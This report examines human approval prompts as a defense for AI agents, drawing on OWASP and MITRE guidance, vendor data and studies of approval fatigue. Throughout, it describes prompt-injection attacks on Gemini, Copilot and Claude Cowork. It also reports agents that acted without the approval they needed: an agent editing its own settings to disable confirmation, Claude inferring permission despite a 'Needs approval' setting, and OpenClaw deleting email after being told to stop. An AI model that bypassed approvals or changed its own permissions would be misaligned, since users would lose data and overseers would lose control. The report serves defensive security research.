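# Human Confirmation as a Defense for the Actions of AI Agents

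## What the confirmation step is and who recommends it

Human confirmation is a safeguard for AI agents, the language-model systems that can run commands, send messages and change files on someone's behalf. Before the agent takes an action that could do serious harm, the software around it stops and asks a person to allow or deny it. Security guidance often calls this "human in the loop". Confirmation mostly covers actions that need special privileges, such as changing who may log in to a system, and irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. Sometimes it also covers changes to the agent's long-term memory, which can affect what the agent does in later sessions.

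A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model with tools, which are programs that search the web, edit a file, send an email or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and gives its inputs. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, receives the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. This loop repeats until the task is complete.

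A model receives the user's request, web pages and strangers' emails as text in the same stream. An attacker can therefore hide an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it as if the user had typed it. This attack is called prompt injection. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, security guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) community, describes a typical case. An assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarize incoming mail, and one message contains instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. Agents also do damage without an attacker, when the model makes something up or misreads a poorly worded request.

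### One action, from request to result

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's mail from suppliers, and one message contains a planted instruction to send a file of contracts to an outside address. The model follows the instruction and writes a tool call to email the file to that address, but the email has not been sent yet.

The harness checks the call against its rules. An allow rule, a standing permission for a named kind of action, might let calls that read mail run at once. A deny rule might forbid sending email to outside recipients. If no rule decides the case, the harness pauses the loop and displays an approval prompt with the tool's name, the recipient and the attachment. If the user allows the action, the harness sends the email. If the user denies it, the harness sends nothing and reports the refusal to the model, which can go back to the summary or try another route.

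Amazon's cloud division, AWS, documents two versions of this confirmation step for agents on its Bedrock service. "User confirmation" pauses the agent before it calls a particular function and sends the function's name and parameter values to the customer's application, which asks the user to approve or refuse. "Return of control" gives the application the call itself, which it can show to a user, check, change the parameters of, or reject. In both versions the customer's application must supply the screen the user sees, so the quality of the prompt depends on whoever wrote that application.

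A developer can imitate the confirmation step by writing "ask before you send email" into the agent's instructions, but this is much weaker. The model reads that sentence in the same stream as the planted one, and if it obeys the planted one, the harness sends the email because it has no rule against doing so. A question that the model merely types into the chat has the same defect, since the harness can still send the email after the user answers no. Many products nevertheless accept written rules of this kind, in files such as the CLAUDE.md of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that enforcement then depends on the model's own compliance, which they call "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". In LLM06, OWASP likewise advises that the systems that carry out an action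 should check every request against policy, and that a language model should not decide which actions are permissible.

Even a proper gate stops the email to the outside address only if all three of these conditions hold. First, the harness must prompt the person. If an allow rule is too broad, or a setting approves everything automatically, the email is sent without a prompt. Second, the prompt must show the true recipient and attachment. Third, the person must pay attention and know enough to see that summarizing supplier mail does not require sending a message.

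Wang and colleagues argue that a person should have the last word, rather than a second model, because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what any judge would need to know. Some of that information, such as how much risk the user will accept, exists only in the user's head, so a more capable model would not recover it. An attacker who can inject instructions into the agent can also try to inject them into the model that judges it. These are good reasons to think that users know best what they want, but they give less support to the idea that users can tell what a proposed action will do. Someone may be sure that they do not want their passwords copied and still fail to recognize the shell command that copies them.

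### The guidance

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. Its mitigation AML.M0029 recommends the confirmation step. According to PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions*, which reproduces the record, a user or another responsible person should approve an agent's actions before it takes them. The approver can be a member of the technical staff or a business expert. Separate tools, including dedicated audit agents, may help, but a human makes the final decision.

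MITRE acknowledges that approvals take time, so it ties the amount of scrutiny to the consequences. Minor, repetitive tasks with basic tools may need very little oversight. An agent in a system where mistakes are serious may need approval from several people in different organizations. According to PromptRiskDB, the mitigation addresses three attack techniques. The record covers who approves and how much oversight is needed, but it sets no standard for what the approver must see.

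Confirmation appears in OWASP's lists as both a remedy and a weakness. According to SC Media's summary, the prompt injection entry (LLM01) in the 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications recommends requiring explicit user confirmation before the model can trigger an irreversible action, so that an injection that gets past the other defenses does less harm.

LLM06 treats a missing confirmation step as a separate flaw, which it calls excessive autonomy. Its example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without the user's confirmation. For the mailbox assistant it offers three fixes: a mail tool that can only read, a login with read-only access, or a requirement that the user review every draft and press "send". OWASP lists human approval among the measures that can prevent excessive agency, and logging and rate limits among those that only limit the damage. This seems generous to human approval,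 because the send button helps only if the user notices that something is wrong, while read-only access makes the forwarded email impossible even if nobody is paying attention.

The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man also recommends requiring explicit approval before an agent sends external emails or deletes data. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends that app makers require human approval for all high-impact operations.

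OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalog of threats specific to agents, recommends confirmation and describes how to defeat it. It recommends that developers require explicit user approval when tools perform financial, medical or administrative functions, and that a human verify AI-generated code before it runs with elevated privileges. For writes to long-term memory, it recommends automated scanning, records of where each piece of information came from, and validation by other agents or external checks, but not user approval.

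The same catalog lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as threat T10. The attacker floods reviewers with requests, sets artificial deadlines or hides critical information until people approve in a hurry. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many prompts, helps the attacker. OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals, capping notifications, spreading reviews across several people and keeping human judgment for high-impact tasks. Like MITRE's similar rule of proportion, this approach depends on software to first sort dangerous actions from harmless ones, so a dangerous action misclassified as harmless never reaches a person.

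The catalog also recommends helping tired reviewers with a concise explanation of each decision, written with an AI's help. This advice is in tension with ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in the separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, also published in December 2025. OWASP (2025) summarizes that risk as confident, polished explanations that misled human operators into approving harmful actions. A short explanation saves a reviewer time, but if it comes from an agent that an attacker has already subverted, it is also the easiest place for the agent to mislead the reviewer. A reviewer who reads only the explanation has not seen the action. ASI09 still includes confirmation among its countermeasures, as multi-step approval before an agent performs risky actions.

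OWASP (2026) released a newer edition of its general list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, on August 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third. The two comments accompanying the September announcement from OWASP (2026) emphasize containment, and neither mentions asking the user to confirm actions. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says that security must assume AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and calls for enforceable controls on what these systems can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, a supporter of the project, wants to limit what a fooled agent can reach before it acts.

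### How common the step is in products

Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Devin and Manus. Fifteen had runtime approval, in which the user approves or rejects individual operations as the agent works. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as the directories an agent may touch, and 14 accepted written policies. No product used "intent anchoring", in which software checks each action against the user's original request without asking the user. Only five of the academic papers in their review concerned runtime approval.

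They read this convergence as large-scale validation because companies with long experience of deployment have independently chosen to keep people involved. The figure of 15 is limited evidence for that, since it includes any system that ships the feature, regardless of how many users leave it on or how carefully they answer. Companies might also ship approval prompts because a dialog box is easy to build, or because it moves some of the responsibility onto the user.

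Michael and Roesner (2026) examined fewer products more closely in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. In late May and early June 2026, they set permissions in five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and watched which actions went ahead. The agents either prompted users frequently or made automated decisions that users could barely see or control.

| Agent | What happened before a sensitive action | What the user could change |
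|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | A prompt for every action under a permission | No way to approve in advance or turn prompts off |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No prompt for actions in its remote browser | No permission settings for that browser |
| Codex | A prompt by default | Optional automated review, for all tools in the session or none |
| Claude chatbot | Usually a prompt; sometimes a model approved the action without notice | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission |
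| Claude Cowork | A prompt by default | No way in the app to withdraw file access from a session |

In the most instructive case, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". The browser's console showed that the tool call was tagged as not requiring approval, and when Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but the user had chosen a setting that implies a prompt, and a model had made the decision instead. The user could prevent this only by blocking or disconnecting the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode went further by opening Gmail from its remote browser, which the ordinary chat mode needed permission to do. All five products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could observe this behavior only from the outside, and such products change quickly.

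Their findings are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' claim that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe. In Claude Code's "auto mode", as Michael and Roesner describe it, a model decides the approvals for all actions. Another mode skips approvals and has no reviewer. A product can therefore count among the 15 with runtime approval and still run for hours without asking anyone, if the user chooses. MITRE's definition allows an automated reviewer to assist the person who approves, but in auto mode the reviewer replaces that person.

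## Attacks in which the user is never properly asked

Security researchers have made agents take sensitive actions with no approval prompt, or after a "yes" the user meant for something else. Two well-documented cases are an attack on Google's Gemini assistant and a flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In each case, a researcher built a working attack on the product and reported it to the vendor.

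### Gemini and the delayed instruction

In November 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Gemini, then called Bard, with content that contained planted instructions. In *Google Gemini*, on his blog Embrace The Red, he reports that the instructions could trigger the tools that look up flights, hotels and videos, but not the Workspace tool, which reads the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google had anticipated prompt injection and prevented Gemini from calling sensitive tools in the same turn (one message from the user and the reply to it) once untrusted content had entered the conversation.

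Google's safeguard checked whether untrusted content had arrived in the current turn, but not whether the user's message called for the tool. The block therefore lapsed as soon as the user sent another message, even though the text of a hostile email Gemini had read stayed in the conversation. Rehberger planted an instruction that would take effect only when the user sent that next message, a technique he calls delayed tool invocation. In his demonstration, the user asked Gemini about an email and then made a new request, and Gemini fetched an unrequested document from the user's Drive.

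This version did little damage by itself because it brought a private document into the user's own chat, and Google had already closed the route Rehberger had earlier used to send such text to an outsider. He warned that the impact would be high if someone found another way to leak data, or if Gemini gained tools that could write as well as read.

Google later added long-term memory to Gemini for paying subscribers. In February 2025 Rehberger published an attack on it in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary, which ends with an offer to say more about the subject. When the user replies, Gemini saves the attacker's false information as memories. In the demonstration, Gemini saved Rehberger's age as 102.

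Gemini never displayed an approval prompt during this attack. It inferred consent from the user's ordinary reply to an unrelated question. The interface showed a notice with a link to the saved memories, but only when the memory tool ran. The attack is good evidence against treating a chat message as permission, but it doesn't show how well explicit prompts work.

Rehberger recommends that Gemini ask explicitly before it saves any new memory, and that every sensitive tool require confirmation once untrusted data has entered the conversation. He also advises users to review their saved memories regularly. An earlier attack had already led to a fix of this kind. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how the attack stole a user's email through a ChatGPT plugin, which afterwards began asking the user before it sent email. Another plugin could make private code repositories public, and OpenAI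 removed it. In the "AI Actions" that replaced plugins, a developer can mark an action as consequential so that ChatGPT asks first, but this protects the user only if the developer remembers to mark it.

His rule for conversations with untrusted data would trigger a prompt for nearly every sensitive action, because an assistant that reads mail or web pages takes in untrusted data in almost every useful session. A prompt for each new memory would interrupt people less often, and it would have stopped this attack if the user had read it.

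Google received the memory report in December 2024 and rated the problem an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant, because false memories can influence later answers and decisions. He added that attacks may become more likely as models handle longer texts, in which a hidden instruction is harder to notice. The likelihood rating was reasonable at the time, since only subscribers had the feature and the victim had to open a hostile document and then keep chatting. The impact rating is harder to defend, because a false memory persists until the user finds and deletes it.

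Google responded more urgently to a broader set of attacks. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini assistants, delivered through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. Some had physical effects, such as opening the windows of a smart home. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical risk. Google told them it had given the fixes high priority and had added defenses including "enhanced user confirmations for sensitive actions".

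Or Yair, one of the three, then tested the repaired assistant for the security company SafeBreach, which published the results on June 3, 2026 as *Gemini's Secret Affair*. The old form of delayed tool invocation now failed every time. By trial and error, Yair worked out that Google had probably started comparing the user's reply with Gemini's previous output, so that a "yes" could authorize a sensitive tool only if Gemini had just asked about it.

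Yair defeated this check with a real request for permission that the user did not notice. A person listening to the voice assistant heard only a harmless question and said yes to that. In his demonstrations, Gemini then opened smart-home windows, put the phone into a video call, saved a false memory and scheduled a recurring task. The new safeguard checked that the answer matched the question, but not that the user had understood the question. SafeBreach therefore advises vendors to track every channel between assistant and user, including output that the user does not perceive.

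A more basic weakness is that the model wrote the permission question while the attacker was steering its output. A planted instruction could not have disguised the question so easily if the harness had written it.

SafeBreach reported the findings on August 17, 2025, and on November 14 Google confirmed that it had mitigated the problem by improving its content classifier, a filter that looks for injected instructions. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google made the fix on its own servers, so users had nothing to install. A better filter lets less hostile text through, but it does not address how Gemini establishes consent when some gets past it.

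### The Copilot agent that could switch approval off

GitHub Copilot's agent mode works inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes confirmation as the primary defense against prompt injection for sensitive tools, such as the one that installs extensions. Since confirming every tool call would be tedious, VS Code let some tools run without asking the user.

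In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent could edit files in the project open in VS Code without asking the user. One of those files held some of VS Code's own settings, including an experimental one that switched off every confirmation. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger showed that an agent following a planted instruction could change this setting and then run shell commands without asking. He demonstrated this on Windows and macOS, and showed that an attacker could go on to take control of the developer's computer.

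The safeguard required approval based on the type of tool the agent wanted to use, so a shell command needed approval but an edit to any file did not. GitHub explains that each edit was already on disk when developers could choose "keep" or "undo", so "keep" did nothing. Michael Stepankin, whom The Stack identifies as the GitHub researcher behind that account, tried a related attack that changed how VS Code started an external tool server. The program he planted opened before he could review the change.

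Stepankin also found two ways to make the agent send a developer's access token to an outside website without confirmation. One exploited one tool's faulty check of trusted web addresses, and the other used a browser tool meant for testing local sites. VS Code now asks the user before either tool opens a new address. The ChatGPT email plugin was also fixed by adding a confirmation prompt.

Rehberger reported the settings flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft reproduced it, told him some weeks later that it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in its August security updates. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) rates its severity 7.8 out of 10, or high, and gives its publication date as August 12. That record lists the affected product as Visual Studio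 2022, a separate program from VS Code, and version 17.14.12 contains the fix.

Rehberger credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security with reporting the same vulnerability, and says that Ari Marzuk seems to have discovered it in parallel. Stepankin was working on the same weakness inside GitHub, so at least four people found it at around the same time. Attackers can probably also find a flaw that so many people found independently.

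The general flaw is that an agent can change its own permissions. If it can freely edit the file that lists which actions need approval, it can exempt any action. Rehberger calls this a "not uncommon design flaw" in agentic systems. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarizes the reports Rehberger published daily in the first half of that August and identifies the same pattern in several of them. The coding agent Amp, for instance, could edit VS Code's settings file to allow itself new shell commands and tool servers. Rehberger adds that developers often run several agents in one project, and one agent could loosen another's settings.

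An attacker does not need to change the settings when the allow rules are too broad from the start, as in another report on Willison's list. Claude Code asked for approval of all but a small set of shell commands. Some of the exempt commands looked up internet addresses, and an attacker could plant an instruction that used such a lookup to send data out.

### How VS Code protects its settings now

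Rehberger would prefer that an agent get a person's approval before modifying any file. A coding agent's main job is editing files, so this would mean many prompts. VS Code chose a narrower rule. According to Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), the release of September 11, 2025 made the agent ask before editing certain sensitive files. By default, these were files in common system folders, files outside the workspace, and "dotfiles", which have names beginning with a period and often hold configuration.

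The same release renamed the setting that approves everything and did not carry over earlier choices, so users who wanted it had to turn it on again. The release also added a warning that appears the first time the setting takes effect. This should alert the user if an agent has silently turned the setting on, unless the user has already accepted the warning for some other reason.

The new protection soon needed fixes of its own. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-62449, a file path handling error that let an attacker bypass the protection for sensitive files. A second flaw, CVE-2025-62453, had the same effect. Microsoft says an attacker with access to a code repository could exploit this second flaw by putting a malicious file there and waiting for a user to ask Copilot to review it.

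As of late 2026, most edits still reach the disk before anyone reviews them, but edits to sensitive files are the exception. Visual Studio Code's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that users can list file patterns for which the editor asks before saving an edit, and its example includes the settings files that Rehberger's attack targeted. The rule covers only supported editing tools, so a shell command that writes to the same file may not trigger the prompt. The editor also doesn't ask if the user has allowed all actions or saved an approval for that exact file.

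Another change affects where permissions come from. When a user of the current Copilot agent chooses "Always Allow" for a shell command or web address, the editor stores the rule in the user's personal settings. Visual Studio Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that the editor passes changes in those settings to the local program that runs the agent, but does not copy the workspace's settings. A hostile edit to a project file should therefore no longer widen these permissions. Unlike a prompt, this protection works even when the user is not paying attention.

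The same guide says the software may run a shell command without a prompt even if the user has written a rule that the command must always have approval. It may do so if it classifies the command as read-only or runs it in a sandbox, an environment that limits the files and network addresses the command can reach. Sandboxing does little to protect the settings file because, according to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the agent's built-in editing tools operate outside the sandbox. Those tools rely on the permission system, so the defense again depends on the approval prompt.

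Companies can also decide centrally, rather than on each computer, whether users may bypass approval. GitHub announced this control for Copilot in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (June 2026). An attacker cannot change the company's policy by altering a project's settings.

### How often such attacks happen

One working demonstration proves that a failure is possible in the version the researcher tested, and these reports were useful because they led to specific repairs. They do not include a success rate, because nobody counted how many people opened a hostile document or how many of those attacks worked. Researchers also look for products that fail and publish what they find, so readers cannot estimate what share of all agents are broken from a long list of broken ones.

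There is little evidence that these attacks have been used in practice. The Hacker News reports no sign that anyone used SafeBreach's technique against actual victims. For the Copilot flaw, GCVE reproduces an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none". That assessment dates from August 13, 2025, one day after the flaw became public, so it does not cover the following months. The same record includes a June 2026 forecast, estimated by a statistical model, that put the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days at about 12%. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, since they are designed to avoid asking the user anything.

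These cases also leave the approval prompt largely untested, because Rehberger's victims never saw one and Yair's did not know they were answering one. Learning whether people catch a dangerous action when the harness shows it to them plainly requires records of real users and controlled experiments.

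## How people use approval prompts in real products

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before it changed a file or ran most shell commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic attributes the high rate largely to approval fatigue. Its engineers write in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that the problem appeared within weeks. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor, another coding tool, but give no figures. Both companies now offer an automated reviewer in place of the prompt, so they have a commercial reason to present human review as weak.

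### What the approval rate can show

A perfect reviewer and a nearly useless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 97 are harmless. A perfect reviewer allows those 97 and refuses the other three, for an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses three prompts at random also approves 97%, but each harmful action has only a 3% chance of being refused.

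Harmful actions are probably much rarer than three in a hundred, which makes the rate even less informative. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the rates for a user who catches every harmful action and one who catches none will differ by only 0.1 percentage points, if they treat harmless actions the same way. Most refusals would then be of harmless actions that the user didn't want.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Neither announcement gives the period or sample its figure is based on.

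Anthropic's comparison of plans with single actions is more useful. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action, so they are willing to say no. But users can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, while they have little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. Even attentive users would therefore reject more plans than commands, so fatigue may explain only part of the gap.

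The most direct evidence about attention comes from *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. That would include someone who approves file reads without looking closely but studies every deletion. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey platform Prolific, and did not aim for a representative sample. Still, they are not selling an automated reviewer, and people are unlikely to exaggerate their own carelessness.

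Respondents who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than other respondents did. This gives little reason to expect that telling people about the danger will be enough to make them read the prompts. It doesn't show that warnings make people less careful, because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

### How many people turn the prompts off

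Many Claude Code users had set up rules so that they saw fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, programs such as Python that run whatever code they receive. An agent with free use of Python can delete files or send data anywhere, so such a rule permits almost everything. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

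62% of users had also at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed. These figures are stronger evidence than the approval rate that human review is often missing, because they don't depend on guessing how carefully users read the prompts. However, a developer who runs the agent in a disposable environment with nothing valuable in it may have good reason to skip the prompts, and Anthropic's figures don't separate such sessions from risky ones.

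Experienced users turn prompts off more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Some of this difference may arise because people who dislike working with an agent probably give up long before their 750th session.

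Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting only partly support it. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented harm, but none of the common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

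Watching an agent is also a different safeguard from approving its actions, because an interruption works only if the user notices in time, and a command can delete a folder in less than a second. By May 2026 Anthropic was more cautious about monitoring, calling it fallible too because the user must be technical and attentive enough to notice the agent going off course. That becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

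### Willison's case for the sandbox

Claude Code users turn on full auto-approval with an option named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Programmers call such settings "YOLO mode", after "you only live once".

In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk at a San Francisco meetup of Claude Code users, Willison (2025) argued both for always using YOLO mode and for never using it. In the default mode, he said, the user has to pay constant attention and approve something every few steps. In YOLO mode the user can leave, which makes it feel like "a completely different product". He had finished three side projects that way in 48 hours. In one, Claude Code spent 40 minutes getting a text-recognition model to run on unfamiliar hardware while Willison had breakfast, and it needed three further messages from him.

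This helps explain why people stop using approval prompts even when they understand the risk. A prompt takes only a few seconds to answer, but the user has to stay at the computer to answer it, and so loses most of the benefit of delegating the work.

Willison argues against the mode because of prompt injection. He advises users to assume that anyone who can get text into the model's context controls what the agent does next. The danger is greatest when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". His example, from Rehberger, is a web page containing a request for help with "debugging". An agent that reads the page may be led to collect the developer's access tokens and send them to the attacker's website.

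His remedy is to run the agent in a sandbox, preferably on someone else's computer. He says that limiting which files the agent can reach is easy, but controlling its network connections is much harder. Network controls matter more for preventing data theft, because an agent that obeys the planted instruction still cannot send data to an attacker it cannot reach.

An internal test at Anthropic supports the emphasis on the network. In February 2026 a researcher there tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. The prompt included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them. A filter for planted instructions has little to detect here, because the instruction comes from the user. An approval prompt may not help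 much either, since the user already believes the task is legitimate. A block on unknown network addresses would have stopped the transfer.

Willison rejects using AI to detect injections because, he argues, a defense that is not 100% reliable is useless for security. Sandboxes are not 100% reliable either, but their network rules apply no matter how persuasive the planted text is, and engineers can usually fix a hole once someone finds it.

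### Where sandboxes fall short

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default. Anthropic reports that it reduced permission prompts by 84%. The company also describes a failure in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its network rules allowed that address. An outside researcher hid instructions in a file, together with a key to an Anthropic account that an attacker would control. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox checked only the address the data was sent to, not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any key other than the session's own.

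A sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from damaging what is inside it, which usually includes the user's project. If the sandbox is too strict, legitimate work fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies 41 public reports of sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work, for example because they blocked a project's tests or its access to a graphics processor. When a command fails in the sandbox, many products offer to rerun it outside. That offer is another approval prompt, which a tired user can accept without reading. Repeated offers also push people to turn the sandbox off altogether.

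Willison (2026) complains that it is hard to know how far to trust a sandbox because vendors rarely document these products thoroughly. He praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

### What 290 public reports show

The 41 sandbox reports are part of a larger study that Zhong and colleagues presented at SOSP 2026, an operating systems research conference. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 described a demonstrated attack (including the Copilot settings flaw, CVE-2025-53773), and 83 described a weakness not shown to cause harm. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

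The model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and user review to 105; a single report could have several causes. In 80 of the 105 reports involving user review, someone had let actions go ahead automatically. One user clicked "allow always" while Google's Gemini command-line agent was installing software, and the agent later deleted the contents of the user's home directory.

In 31 reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information. OpenAI's Codex, for example, showed only the first of several commands joined together. Even a complete command can be uninformative. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever code the file contains. A user could read every such prompt carefully and still approve something harmful, so reducing fatigue would not solve this problem.

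These counts cannot show how often approval prompts fail, because people post about lost files and rarely about a prompt that worked. The collection contains one such success, in which Copilot proposed deleting an entire folder when the user had asked it to move a file, and the prompt gave the user a chance to refuse. Products with busy public issue pages will also appear more often, because 205 of the 290 reports came from GitHub issues, where developers discuss software faults.

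The study also has no count of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so its 80 reports cannot establish that auto-approval makes harm more likely. For example, automatic approval contributed to 28% of the reports, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts bypassed. This comparison is rough because the two figures cover different products and periods. There are good reasons to think auto-approval does make harm more likely, but the reports mainly add concrete examples of how the harm happens.

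### When the agent loses the instruction to ask

In 28 reports, a user's instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, the text the model can take into account at one time. When a session grows too long for the context, the harness replaces earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits a rule such as "ask before deleting", the model no longer has it. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone cannot fix this.

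The best-known case, which is not among the 290 reports, happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, in a message that Willison reproduces, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting her mail and continued after she told it to stop several times within a few minutes.

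The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* relies on Yue's own report, and she was not certain of the whole explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed all the instructions she could find that told the agent to "be proactive", and wondered whether she had missed one. Either way, her request for confirmation was only text for the model to follow, whereas an approval rule in the harness would still have applied after compaction or with a leftover instruction in place.

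### Reviewing the changes at the end

Zhong and colleagues propose moving most of the user's review from before each command to the end of the session. They built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files while letting the agent work as if those changes had taken effect. When the agent finishes, the user sees which files it added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the result, a decision the agent cannot make itself.

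After each command, YoloFS also shows the agent what changed and lets it return to an earlier state. But reading a secret can't be undone, so when a command tries to access a sensitive location, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user first. The prompt shows the file and the operation, such as reading a private login key, so the user doesn't have to work out what the command will do.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly did damage, such as a code-checking tool that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job, but the real files were intact and the user could still reject the changes.

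They also ran 112 routine file tasks. Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% of them and needed 0.4 user interactions per task. Without YoloFS, it completed 98% and needed 0.9. Codex also needed 0.4, by running commands in a sandbox and asking the user when a command had to run outside it. The YoloFS count includes permission requests during the work but not the final review, so it understates what the user has to do.

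Reviewing actual changes is easier than predicting what a command will do, and it lets the user leave while the agent works. It also matches what developers said when Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy. More than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. But YoloFS can only hold back changes to files, so it cannot recall an email or restore a remote database.

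The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a program answered the permission requests instead of a person. After a long session, the final list could cover hundreds of files, and a user in a hurry might accept it as readily as any other prompt. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether people would spot the three harmful changes that Claude had accepted.

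## Experiments on human and automated reviewers

Experimenters can plant dangerous actions and measure what share of them people miss. Three studies from 2026 did this, and one also gave the same commands to an automated reviewer.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

For a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

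The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue during the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they already missed about 83% at the start. They may have brought from their own work a habit of approving prompts without reading them, or failed to understand the commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people.

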